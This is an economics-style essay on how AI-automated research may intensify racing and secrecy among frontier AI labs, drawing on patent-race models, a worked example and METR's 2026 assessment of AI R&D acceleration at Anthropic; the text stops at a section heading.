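# Racing and openness among developers when AI automates research

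## The argument that cheap research intensifies racing and secrecy

In automated research, AI systems choose, run or interpret much of the work that human researchers used to do. By late 2026 it was routine inside the frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest current capability, and it had made some kinds of discovery very cheap. Each frontier lab faces two choices whose payoffs depend on what its rivals do. It can race, or it can pace, which means developing more slowly than it could so that safety work keeps up. It can also share its findings or hide them. The worry is that cheap research pushes labs to race and to hide their findings, which makes competition among them more winner-take-all and less safe.

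Mathematics gives an idea of the prices. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. The computing for all ten cost roughly $2,000 at the rates OpenAI charges for one of its models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That figure excludes failures. OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. On 6 October the company published 722 more manuscripts, drawn from about 4,000 attempted problems. Most results took about three hours of computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722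 manuscripts* (2026).

Automation of AI research is further along in some tasks than in others. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models).

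### Two races

The mathematics is part of a race to use AI for discoveries in other fields, such as proofs, drug candidates and new materials, while the agent-workdays are part of a race to use AI to make better AI. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by using the term "AI R&D" only for scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems.

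A lab that builds a better AI gains a better researcher, which can immediately start work on its own successor, whereas whoever proves the next theorem starts more or less afresh. Toner and colleagues found that frontier labs already use their own best models, often before public release, to build the next ones. The labs also have a head start in using these models because their staff know which tasks a model handles well and tend to develop and test models with AI research in mind, since it is the work they know best.

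The race to build AI is connected to the races in other research fields. OpenAI produced its mathematical results with an unreleased model, so a lab that pulls ahead in AI development can enter other fields with a tool that nobody else has.

AI agents do much of the work of AI research, but in one test that bears on the race to make AI, they did badly at a complete project that began with finding the idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, examined whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

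### Why knowledge is hard to sell

The technique in Owen and Bye's test, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes, also illustrates an old problem in economics. Its inventors had to discover it, but anyone else can read the paper and use it, and any number of people can do so at once without using it up. The inventors could not easily have sold it in private either, because buyers want to know what an idea is before paying for it, and once they know, they no longer need to pay.

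Economists call the share of an invention's value that its inventor can capture its appropriability. When that share is low, firms tend to do too little research, a point that Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, trace to Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. The value of a research tool is especially hard to capture because it appears only later, in products that other people make with the tool, and the inventor may have no contract with any of them. Much of what a frontier lab learns has the same problem, because it consists of interim discoveries that speed up work towards the final product.

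Societies have found four main ways to reward inventors. A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description of the invention. Secrecy needs no law to begin with; the inventor tells nobody and earns money from the product. A prize pays for the invention once, and everyone may then use it for free. Scientists work largely for credit, which under the priority rule goes to whoever publishes a result first.

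Anyone can read a patented method, but not everyone may use it, whereas a method that is published or wins a prize is open for anyone to read and use. A secret method is unavailable to others until someone copies it or discovers it independently, and independent discovery may not take long. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that a publicly available Claude model reproduced about half of OpenAI's ten August results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. eWeek reported this but cautioned that it still needed a like-for-like comparison.

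AI may also change the balance between inventing and copying. In a comment printed with the 2019 chapter, the economist Matthew Mitchell observed that AI could be a technology for innovation or a very efficient method of imitation. The case for strong patents often weakens when innovation becomes cheaper and typically strengthens when imitation does.

### Three things called openness

A developer can be "open" in at least three ways, and doing one does not commit it to the others.

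A developer can publish its findings without releasing the model that produced them. OpenAI did this in October with its mathematics papers, as Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI maths release*. Researchers challenged the company over the closed model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Readers can check the proofs in those papers, but they cannot give the model new problems.

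A developer can release a model's weights, the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify the model. Those users may still know little about how the developer built it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes public disclosure about the science and common practices of AI development as minimal for both closed and open-weight models.

A company can also disclose how capable and how safe its systems are. OpenAI's figures on agent-workdays are one example. Toner and colleagues describe such disclosure as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. Their reasons are that companies have little incentive to collect the information, some of it is commercially sensitive, and a company raising money may prefer to release the parts that suit its story. IFP, a think tank, has recommended that frontier companies publicly share what they know about trends and risks in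 automated AI research.

In principle, a lab could disclose a good deal about safety without giving away any discovery. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that monitoring how much computing power a lab devotes to safety leaves its capability findings private. In practice, the two kinds of information can be hard to separate, because much of the best evidence of how fast a lab is moving can also help its competitors move faster. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential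 information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### An early forecast of racing

The economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern anticipated part of this in the working-paper version of their study (2018). They proposed that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, might be a new general-purpose "method of invention". They adapted the phrase from one that Zvi Griliches used about hybrid corn in 1957. Double-cross hybridization was worth far more than any single variety of corn, because breeders could use it to produce a new variety for each locality. The economists also give the example of optical lenses, which were useful in spectacles but also opened whole fields of inquiry when used in telescopes and microscopes.

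They thought deep learning stood out because it seemed able to change the process of invention across many fields at once. Brain scanning had transformed one science but had little to offer most others, and industrial robots made goods more cheaply without changing how anyone invents. To show breadth, they counted publications and found that by the end of 2015 nearly two-thirds of AI papers appeared outside computer science. They had much less evidence that deep learning could change invention itself. Their leading example was the drug-discovery company Atomwise, but the new methods had yet to bring a drug to market in that field.

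They therefore forecast "a period of racing", in which companies would try to control critical large datasets and the algorithms built for particular applications. The race would be mainly for data, because the basic algorithms were public but their performance depended on training data, which companies could keep to themselves. If more data meant better predictions, and a better product brought in more data, an early entrant could build a lead that latecomers would struggle to close. Companies would therefore duplicate one another's work as they rushed to be first. Each would then keep its own data private, and research would suffer because nobody could work with the pooled data. To counter this, they proposed encouraging transparency and the sharing of core datasets among public and private bodies.

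They hedged the forecast, noting that research might be easier to enter when it relies on machines instead of specialists, since a newcomer can rent a machine. In 2019, by their count, probably more than twenty firms were still doing significant research on self-driving vehicles, and none had a decisive advantage, although they suspected that the hope of future market power had drawn so many in.

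Developers did start racing, and they do guard what they know. Anthropic made its redactions to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Companies also compete for computing power. Toner and colleagues expect that if AI research becomes highly automated, access to computing power will largely determine how much an organisation can speed up. Labs now make some of the data themselves. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

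The 2018 forecast also covered a narrower range of harms, mainly monopoly and slower innovation, with privacy and bias as further concerns. The idea that racing might end in a catastrophe for every competitor comes from the separate literature on AI safety.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the economics of invention and the concern about safety give an argument with six premises.

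1. Cheaper research raises effort and draws in rivals. When an experiment costs less, each developer runs more of them, and outsiders who could never have hired a research staff can rent the equivalent.

2. Most of the reward goes to whoever is first. The second lab to reach a given capability may have spent just as much and worked just as well, but the customers, the investment and the commercial leadership have largely gone elsewhere.

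3. A lead in automated research feeds on itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the cycle: a lab's internal models help to build a more capable system, which then takes over as the automated researcher and helps to build the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as a sign that this could compound very quickly. A lab in that position also has a reason to keep its best model in-house for longer.

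4. Hiding findings pays better than patenting or publishing them. A patent tells rivals how the method works, and a paper hands it to them. If the finding is a faster way to do research, they can use it to catch up.

5. Care for safety costs speed, while the danger is shared. Safety research and capability research draw on the same chips. In Gan's model a catastrophe that starts at any one lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain, yet each lab weighs only its own loss. With three equal labs, each therefore counts a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan calls the remainder that falls on others, and that the lab leaves out of its reckoning, the hazard externality.

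6. Rivals cannot see or trust each other well enough to slow down together. A lab that holds back alone may simply lose its place. On 29 September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties, Gan notes, and does not address how fast the labs develop.

The three conclusions need different amounts of support. Competition becomes more winner-take-all if early arrival earns most of the reward and a lead then grows. It also becomes more secretive only if hiding a discovery is more profitable than the alternatives. The conclusion about safety needs the most support, because it also assumes that rivals cannot agree to slow down and check that everyone has done so. A shared danger would do less harm if they could.

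The premises also fit the two races unequally, since the self-reinforcing lead and the shared danger belong mainly to the race to build better AI. A mathematician beaten to a proof usually loses only the credit. The winner's theorem does not endanger the loser, and it seldom makes the winner much faster at proving the next one.

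## The patent race and what falling research costs do to it

The first premise is that cheaper research raises effort and draws in rivals. Economists have studied this question since the late 1970s, usually with a model called the patent race, in which rivals spend on research and the first to succeed takes most or all of a reward. The reward can come from a legal patent or from a lead in the market.

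A race can intensify because each firm works harder or because more firms join, and one can happen without the other. Either usually leads to an earlier discovery, so an earlier discovery doesn't prove that any single firm is working harder, as one of the first models showed.

### Buying a chance of discovery

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models the date of a discovery as random. Each firm's upfront research spending sets its discovery rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery. A firm with a rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average, though it could succeed tomorrow or in ten years. Spending more raises the rate, eventually with diminishing returns. If someone makes the discovery, the chance that a given firm was first is its own rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates.

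When a firm spends more on research, it brings the discovery forward and takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. The firm counts both as gains, but the second gain is only a transfer from its rivals. Each firm ignores the loss it causes the others, so they all spend more than they would if they decided together. Loury also found that too many firms enter when entry is open.

In Loury's model of a patent race, adding a firm makes each of the others spend less. The discovery still comes earlier on average, because the new firm adds more than the others cut.

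*Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes Loury's model so that each firm pays a running cost until any firm succeeds, on top of any entry fee. This reverses the effect of rivals on effort, so each firm works harder when it has more of them. A fast rival still lowers a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens how long the firm has to pay. A lab that rents computing power by the hour is closer to this model, while a lab that must build a data centre before it can start is closer to Loury's.

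Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also considered how firms choose among research projects. They found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, and that firms may move too fast and take too little risk.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that firms in these early models choose their investment only once. They can't build up a lead, so the models leave out much of what people fear about automated research. The models are still useful for isolating the effect of a change in cost.

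### A worked example

Suppose two identical firms race in the way Lee and Wilde describe, with no entry fee. Each chooses a discovery rate λ and pays cλ²/2 a year until one of them succeeds, so doubling the rate quadruples the yearly cost. The winner receives V = 100, and the interest rate r is 0.05. If the rival's rate is μ, a firm's expected payoff is

(λV − cλ²/2) / (r + λ + μ).

The numerator is the firm's expected winnings per year minus its yearly cost. The denominator accounts for interest and the chance that either firm ends the race.

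Each firm picks the λ that maximises this payoff and takes μ as given. Because the firms are identical, μ equals λ in equilibrium, and the condition becomes

(V − cλ)(r + 2λ) = λV − cλ²/2.

If the firms instead chose together, to maximise the sum of their payoffs, neither would gain by taking the reward from the other. Their condition would be

λ² + rλ = rV/c.

If c falls from 100 to 10, any given discovery rate costs a tenth as much. The research bill in the table is the two firms' combined expected spending, discounted to the start of the race.

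| | Discovery rate per firm | Average wait | Research bill | Payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 100, racing | 0.68 | 8.8 months | 32.9 | 31.8 |
| c = 100, joint choice | 0.20 | 30 months | 8.9 | 40.0 |
| c = 10, racing | 6.68 | 27 days | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| c = 10, joint choice | 0.68 | 8.8 months | 3.3 | 46.6 |

The racing figures satisfy the condition. Both sides are about 44.95 when c = 100 and λ = 0.6822, and about 445 when c = 10 and λ = 6.6832.

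When research becomes ten times cheaper, racing effort goes from 3.4 to 9.8 times the level the two firms would choose together, yet each firm's payoff barely changes. The firms still spend about a third of the reward on research, and they use the whole saving to finish in four weeks instead of nine months. If they chose their effort together, they would keep most of the saving and still make the discovery about as soon as the racing firms did at the old cost.

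Even free research would hardly help them. As c approaches zero, each racer's payoff rises only to a third of the reward, or 33.3.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) describes something similar in academic publishing. AI makes it easier for everyone to write a good paper, but the number of places in prestigious journals stays the same. Editors and referees raise their standards, and researchers spend the time they save on writing longer and more technical papers.

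The model's results on effort per firm support the premise. Each racer gains 1.4 from the fall in cost, but the amount each loses by racing instead of coordinating grows from 8.2 to 13.4.

### Cheap experiments and cheap entry

Cheaper experiments do little to attract a new rival, because competition in the race uses up the saving. If a third identical firm joined, each firm would earn 19.5 at c = 100 and 20.0 at c = 10. If getting started costs 25, two firms would find the race worth entering at either level of c, but a third would stay out.

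Lowering the cost of entry has a much stronger effect. *Patents' "Self-Consistency" Question*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, presents a simple model in which every entrant pays the same fixed cost and has the same chance of winning. In its example, one entrant has a 25% chance of making the discovery, and a second raises the overall chance to 30%. If each further entrant also adds five percentage points and the reward is 100, four firms enter when entry costs 10, and ten enter when it costs 7.

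The spread of the personal computer offers a historical parallel. *The Democratization of U.S. Research and Development after 1980* (Hunt and Nakamura, 2010) found that firms with 5,000 or fewer employees did only 15% of US corporate research and development in 1980. Over the next two decades, corporate research nearly doubled relative to GDP, and smaller firms accounted for almost all of the increase. Hunt and Nakamura attribute this largely to a fall in the cost of entry, because computers took over much of the work that had once required a company selling a new product to have a large sales and clerical staff. Established firms also increased their research, and reacted particularly strongly to research by rivals. This explanation is less certain than the spending figures, because it rests on how well the pattern fits a model of falling barriers to entry.

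Automated research lowers the cost of getting started far more in some fields than in others. Someone working on an open problem in mathematics can rent a capable model for an afternoon, but building a frontier model still takes a great deal of computing power, however cheap the researchers have become. So the second half of the premise fits the race to use AI for discoveries better than the race to build AI.

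### Whether the extra speed is waste

The joint choice in the example is best for the two firms, but the race could still be better for society because inventors capture only part of an invention's value.

At the old cost, it would do so if the discovery were worth more than about 320 to society, a little over three times the winner's reward. At the new cost, the discovery would have to be worth about 950. By then the firms' joint choice has already cut the average wait to under nine months, so a race would remove less delay but cost as much as before.

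Bryan and Williams, in *Innovation*, review estimates of how much society gains from research. They recognise that racing firms ignore the harm they do to each other, and that a slightly better product can take a whole market while adding little value. Even so, in the evidence they survey, the social returns to research are well above the private returns. A 2013 study found them at least twice as high, after allowing for sales that firms took from each other.

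This is a serious objection to treating every race as wasteful. For most of the period these estimates cover, the usual problem seems to have been too little research. But a ratio of returns across the economy doesn't directly measure the value of making one discovery a few months sooner, and the estimates come from a time when research was expensive. In the example, the case for racing weakens as costs fall, and it weakens further if speed itself creates a danger that all the firms share.

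Cheaper research, by contrast, makes extra entrants easier to justify. In the law review model, another firm is worth having if the chance of discovery it adds, multiplied by the discovery's value to society, exceeds the firm's cost. If a firm adds five percentage points and costs 10, the discovery must be worth more than 200. If the cost drops to 7, the discovery must be worth more than 140. Firms in that model can't respond to cheaper research by working harder, so a lower cost saves each of them money.

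### Parallel work and duplicated work

In the classic models, having several labs work on the same problem is partly useful, even though only one of them will be first. Each firm's luck is independent of the others', so a second firm working at the same rate halves the average wait. If the labs try different approaches, one may succeed where the others would have failed.

The benefit shrinks when the labs try the same things. If two labs made the same attempts in the same order, the second would add nothing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) allows for a milder form of this overlap by letting each firm's discovery rate fall as more firms take part. It also reviews work warning that researchers who use similar AI tools may converge on the same ideas.

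The evidence on whether AI narrows the range of research is mixed. One study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 found that researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by only 4.63%. A good tool can also lead researchers into neglected areas, as happened after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, when researchers did more basic work on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

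This problem may be worse for AI developers than for scientists in general. The Claude model quickly reproduced some of OpenAI's August results, which suggests that models from competing companies can often reach the same discoveries. This evidence is weak, because a model is more likely to succeed on problems chosen because another model has just solved them. But if the pattern holds, two labs running similar systems on similar problems add less than two independent teams would.

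Openness can reduce duplicated research. A 1999 US law required the patent office to publish most patent applications after 18 months, whether or not it granted them. Bryan and Williams cite a 2020 study suggesting that inventors duplicated less of each other's work afterwards.

### What could hold effort back

The racers in the example increase their discovery rates almost tenfold because they can buy as much research as they like. AI labs can't do this because they compete for limited computing power and some experiments take time to run.

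Suppose a chip shortage limits each firm in the example to a discovery rate of 1 a year. When c falls to 10, both firms go up to that limit and would go further if they could. Each then earns 46.3, almost as much as under the joint choice and far more than in an unlimited race. The shortage works like an agreement to go slowly, without any negotiation. In practice, chip sellers would probably raise their prices and take much of that gain, in which case the labs' research costs would not fall as far.

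A limit on total resources also doesn't determine how labs use their share. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry divides a fixed pool of resources. In this model, splitting the industry among more firms moves resources towards speed.

Work that AI can't do may also slow progress. In several models that Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, the steps that are hardest to improve limit how much automation can speed up the rest. They also cite a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

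Cheaper research can also shrink the reward, which the example holds fixed at 100. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, a successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it. Automation makes research cheaper and more productive for everyone, so more firms can enter and the next innovation arrives sooner, ending the monopoly earlier.

In the example, at 5% interest, a reward of 100 is worth the same as an income of 5 a year forever. If the income instead ends when a similar pair of firms makes the next discovery, the expected reward is about 17 at the old research cost and only 6 at the new one, because the tenfold fall in cost raises each firm's discovery rate from 0.12 to 0.40. Premise 1 still holds, but with much less force, and how much less depends on how long a winner can expect to stay ahead.

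The threat of displacement may also change what firms work on. Bazzichi and colleagues find that automation can at first encourage firms to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but can produce radical innovations. Past a certain level of automation, firms may return to safer, incremental work, because a radical success no longer stays profitable for long enough. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's worry that firms will do research too fast and take too few risks could therefore become more relevant as research gets cheaper.

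### How often firms race in practice

For decades economists had little evidence on how common such races were, because a winning patent is easy to find but the loser may leave no trace. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found a way to identify both winners and losers. US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. Thompson and Kuhn searched the patent office's records for cases in which an examiner rejected part of an application because another, filed less than 18 months earlier, already covered it. In one such pair, two makers of heart devices applied eight months apart to patent ways of identifying cardiac events.

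By this measure, 10 to 11% of patents were in races. The share was 15.7% in computing, 13% in communications and 4.9% in biotechnology. These figures exclude races in which one side gave up before filing and races for discoveries that nobody tried to patent, so they provide little direct evidence about AI labs that keep their methods secret.

Research costs may explain the gap between computing and biotechnology, which would support the premise. Writing software costs less than running clinical trials, and Thompson and Kuhn suggest that expensive races may have led drug companies to merge, leaving fewer competitors. But they also point out that patents are usually weaker in computing, and that inventors there may be able to patent smaller steps. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

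About a third of the losers abandoned their applications, compared with roughly 12% of winners, and the other two-thirds received a narrower patent. Thompson and Kuhn looked at pairs filed within six months of each other, where the order of filing seemed close to random. Winners later did 14% more related research, judging by how often their later patents cited the contested one. Losers tended to move further away from the original invention, apparently to work around the winner's patent.

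Winning or losing a single race had no detectable effect on a company's total research spending. Large firms run many projects at once and win about as many races as they lose. Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, proposes that losing can spur a company to innovate more than winning would, because of its managers' own concerns. The patent record gives little reason to think that the loser of one race usually gives up on research.

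## Winner-take-all rewards and leads that grow

Firms that lose one patent race usually keep doing research, which is some evidence against the second premise, that most of the reward goes to whoever is first. But those firms could enter their next race on roughly equal terms. Under the third premise, the winner of one round of automated AI research starts the next with a better AI researcher than the loser has.

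### What a head start is worth

In a textbook patent race, the firm that finishes a day earlier gets everything. Few markets work like that, so it makes sense to treat winner-take-all as a matter of degree. Gan does this with a rule that links the chance of winning a commercial prize to the date on which each lab arrives. A head start of t months multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by

e^(κt),

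where κ is the contest sensitivity. If κ is zero, arriving early doesn't help at all. If κ is very large, the first to arrive almost always wins, as in the textbook race.

Gan sets κ at about 0.075 a month, so a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.5. Between two otherwise equal labs, one with a year's lead has a 71% chance of winning, and one with a three-month lead has a 56% chance. For a three-month lead to give a 90% chance, κ would have to be about 0.73, nearly ten times as high.

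Gan chose the value of 0.075 because it makes three racing labs in his safety model put half their computing power into capability research. The value isn't based on data on sales or market shares, and the true figure for AI could be much higher or lower.

Even a low κ can produce a hard race if the prize is big enough. When two labs are level, a one-month head start raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points, so with a $100 billion prize, that month is worth almost $2 billion. An extra month is worth only about half as much to a lab that already leads by two years, since it would probably win anyway.

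The rule also doesn't specify how much the loser gets. If two labs split half of the total reward equally and the winner takes the other half, a year's lead raises the leader's expected share of the total from 50% to only 61%.

Premise 2 requires winner-take-all rewards, under which later arrivals do badly. Such rewards differ from market concentration, meaning that a few firms make most of the sales. The cost of building a frontier model could limit a market to three or four firms even if it made no difference which of them arrived first. Winner-take-all rewards also differ from a first-mover advantage, which is any benefit of having been early, such as a familiar brand, because a company can have that advantage while later arrivals also do well.

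In AI, developers behind the leaders do find customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) described a market in which OpenAI and Anthropic had been a duopoly but now faced competition from models with open weights. Two of these models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. One company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's interface for developers had handled at the end of March. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price.

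Anthropic's revenue is still consistent with a large reward for being ahead. But cheap substitutes limit what a leader can charge, and Cloutier and colleagues report fears that these substitutes will turn models into a commodity and ruin the frontier labs' margins. If that happened, the labs could race hard for a reward that none of them would keep for long.

### When rivals can watch each other

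A head start can also change how hard rivals try. The earliest patent-race models leave this out, but in the 1980s economists began to study races in which firms react to each other's progress.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with a tiny head start can drive its rivals out if they cannot overtake it by surprise. If two labs can each take at most one step a month towards a product and one is a step ahead, the leader can match any burst of effort from the follower. The follower gains nothing from its spending, so it does best to quit. This is called pre-emption, and once the leader is alone it can slow down.

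The follower stays in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. That can happen when a lucky discovery lets it skip ahead, or when the leader learns of the follower's progress too late to respond.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race without luck and also found that the weaker competitor gives up at once. A competitor can be stronger because it is closer to the finish, has lower costs, or values the prize more. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added luck and found that followers keep trying, though less hard than the leader, and that both sides try hardest when they are close together.

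The two-firm example from the previous section behaves the same way if each firm must make an interim discovery before the final one. Suppose each discovery has the same running costs as before, only the final one pays 100, and each firm immediately sees the other's progress. The table gives each firm's yearly discovery rate and its expected payoff from that point on.

| Position | Rate, c = 100 | Payoff, c = 100 | Rate, c = 10 | Payoff, c = 10 |
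|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two discoveries to go | 0.36 | 21.4 | 3.59 | 25.6 |
| Ahead, one to go | 0.43 | 57.1 | 3.85 | 61.5 |
| Behind, two to go | 0.25 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 8.1 |
| Level, one to go | 0.68 | 31.8 | 6.68 | 33.2 |

When one firm makes the interim discovery, the other firm cuts its effort by about 30%. If the follower then catches up, it almost triples its effort, and the former leader speeds up too.

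The example also shows that cheaper research need not make a race more winner-take-all. When research becomes ten times cheaper, everything happens roughly ten times faster, but the firm with the interim discovery goes on to win about 80% of the time, compared with about 82% at the old cost.

These premises are in tension. If a small lead were enough to settle the contest, followers would give up and the race would calm down after an initial scramble for that lead. A race stays intense for longer when followers have a real chance of winning.

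Some features of AI favour pre-emption. Larger training runs have brought fairly predictable gains, so a lab with more chips can expect to stay ahead, and public releases show labs roughly where their rivals stand. Leapfrogging is more likely when progress depends on unexpected ideas or when labs hide work in progress. Copying also makes leapfrogging easier, since a follower can skip steps that the leader had to work out.

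The example leaves out how a lead can improve a firm's ability to do research, which matters a great deal in AI. In the example, the firm ahead has one fewer discovery to make, but its researchers are no better than its rival's.

### Models that improve their successors

The feedback loop in AI research makes progress accelerate only if research speeds up by more than the remaining work gets harder. If a new model makes research 20% faster, progress speeds up when the next improvement takes 10% more work, but slows down when it takes 30% more.

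Cotra estimates how much research labour must speed up for AI to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so if AI doubles the pace by improving algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, Cotra's simple model needs labour to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she guesses that the speed-up needed by now is around tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelvefold.

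By this estimate, researchers have to work ten times as fast for AI to progress twice as fast. The loop could still compound, but much of the extra labour goes into overcoming scarce computing power and harder problems.

More direct measures of labour are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

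### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence on the loop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

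The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

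METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the old rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

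Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic's redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

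Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported that internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The two findings are closer than they seem, because if AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone brings the rate to only about 1.7. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold of twofold acceleration, while Cotra took METR's evidence as a sign that Anthropic had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

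This is good evidence that the loop has started, but much weaker evidence that it is increasing anyone's lead, because METR studied only one company. OpenAI's staff also rely heavily on agents, so the same process may be speeding up several labs at once.

### Choosing which experiments to run

If computing power for experiments limits progress, a lab gains a lot from choosing its experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested described each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

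The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for a human. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

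Final scores improved more slowly. Models' best results relative to the experts' doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, even though newer models reached a given result much faster.

The models also produced no really new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component in 540 of the models' final submissions that was missing from the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods. The human experts didn't produce any new components either, so the tasks may not have required them.

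Each task also came with a fast and reliable way to score results, which much real research lacks. When the researchers removed this scoring from four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

The lack of invention may matter more to the race between labs than the average efficiency does. If progress comes mainly from combining and tuning known methods, the lab with the most computing power can expect to do more of it and stay ahead. A follower has a better chance of overtaking the leader when progress comes from an unexpected idea.

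At a workshop that Toner and colleagues described in January 2026, experts disagreed about how far such limits would hold back automated research. Some expected scarce computing power and the tasks that AI couldn't do to limit progress, while others thought automation could overcome these limits. Later evidence favours the second group on some points. *TasteVal* suggests that better choices can partly make up for scarce computing power, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic redacted, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has also described large gaps in its models' judgement when they choose goals.

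### The same lead in months, a wider gap in capability

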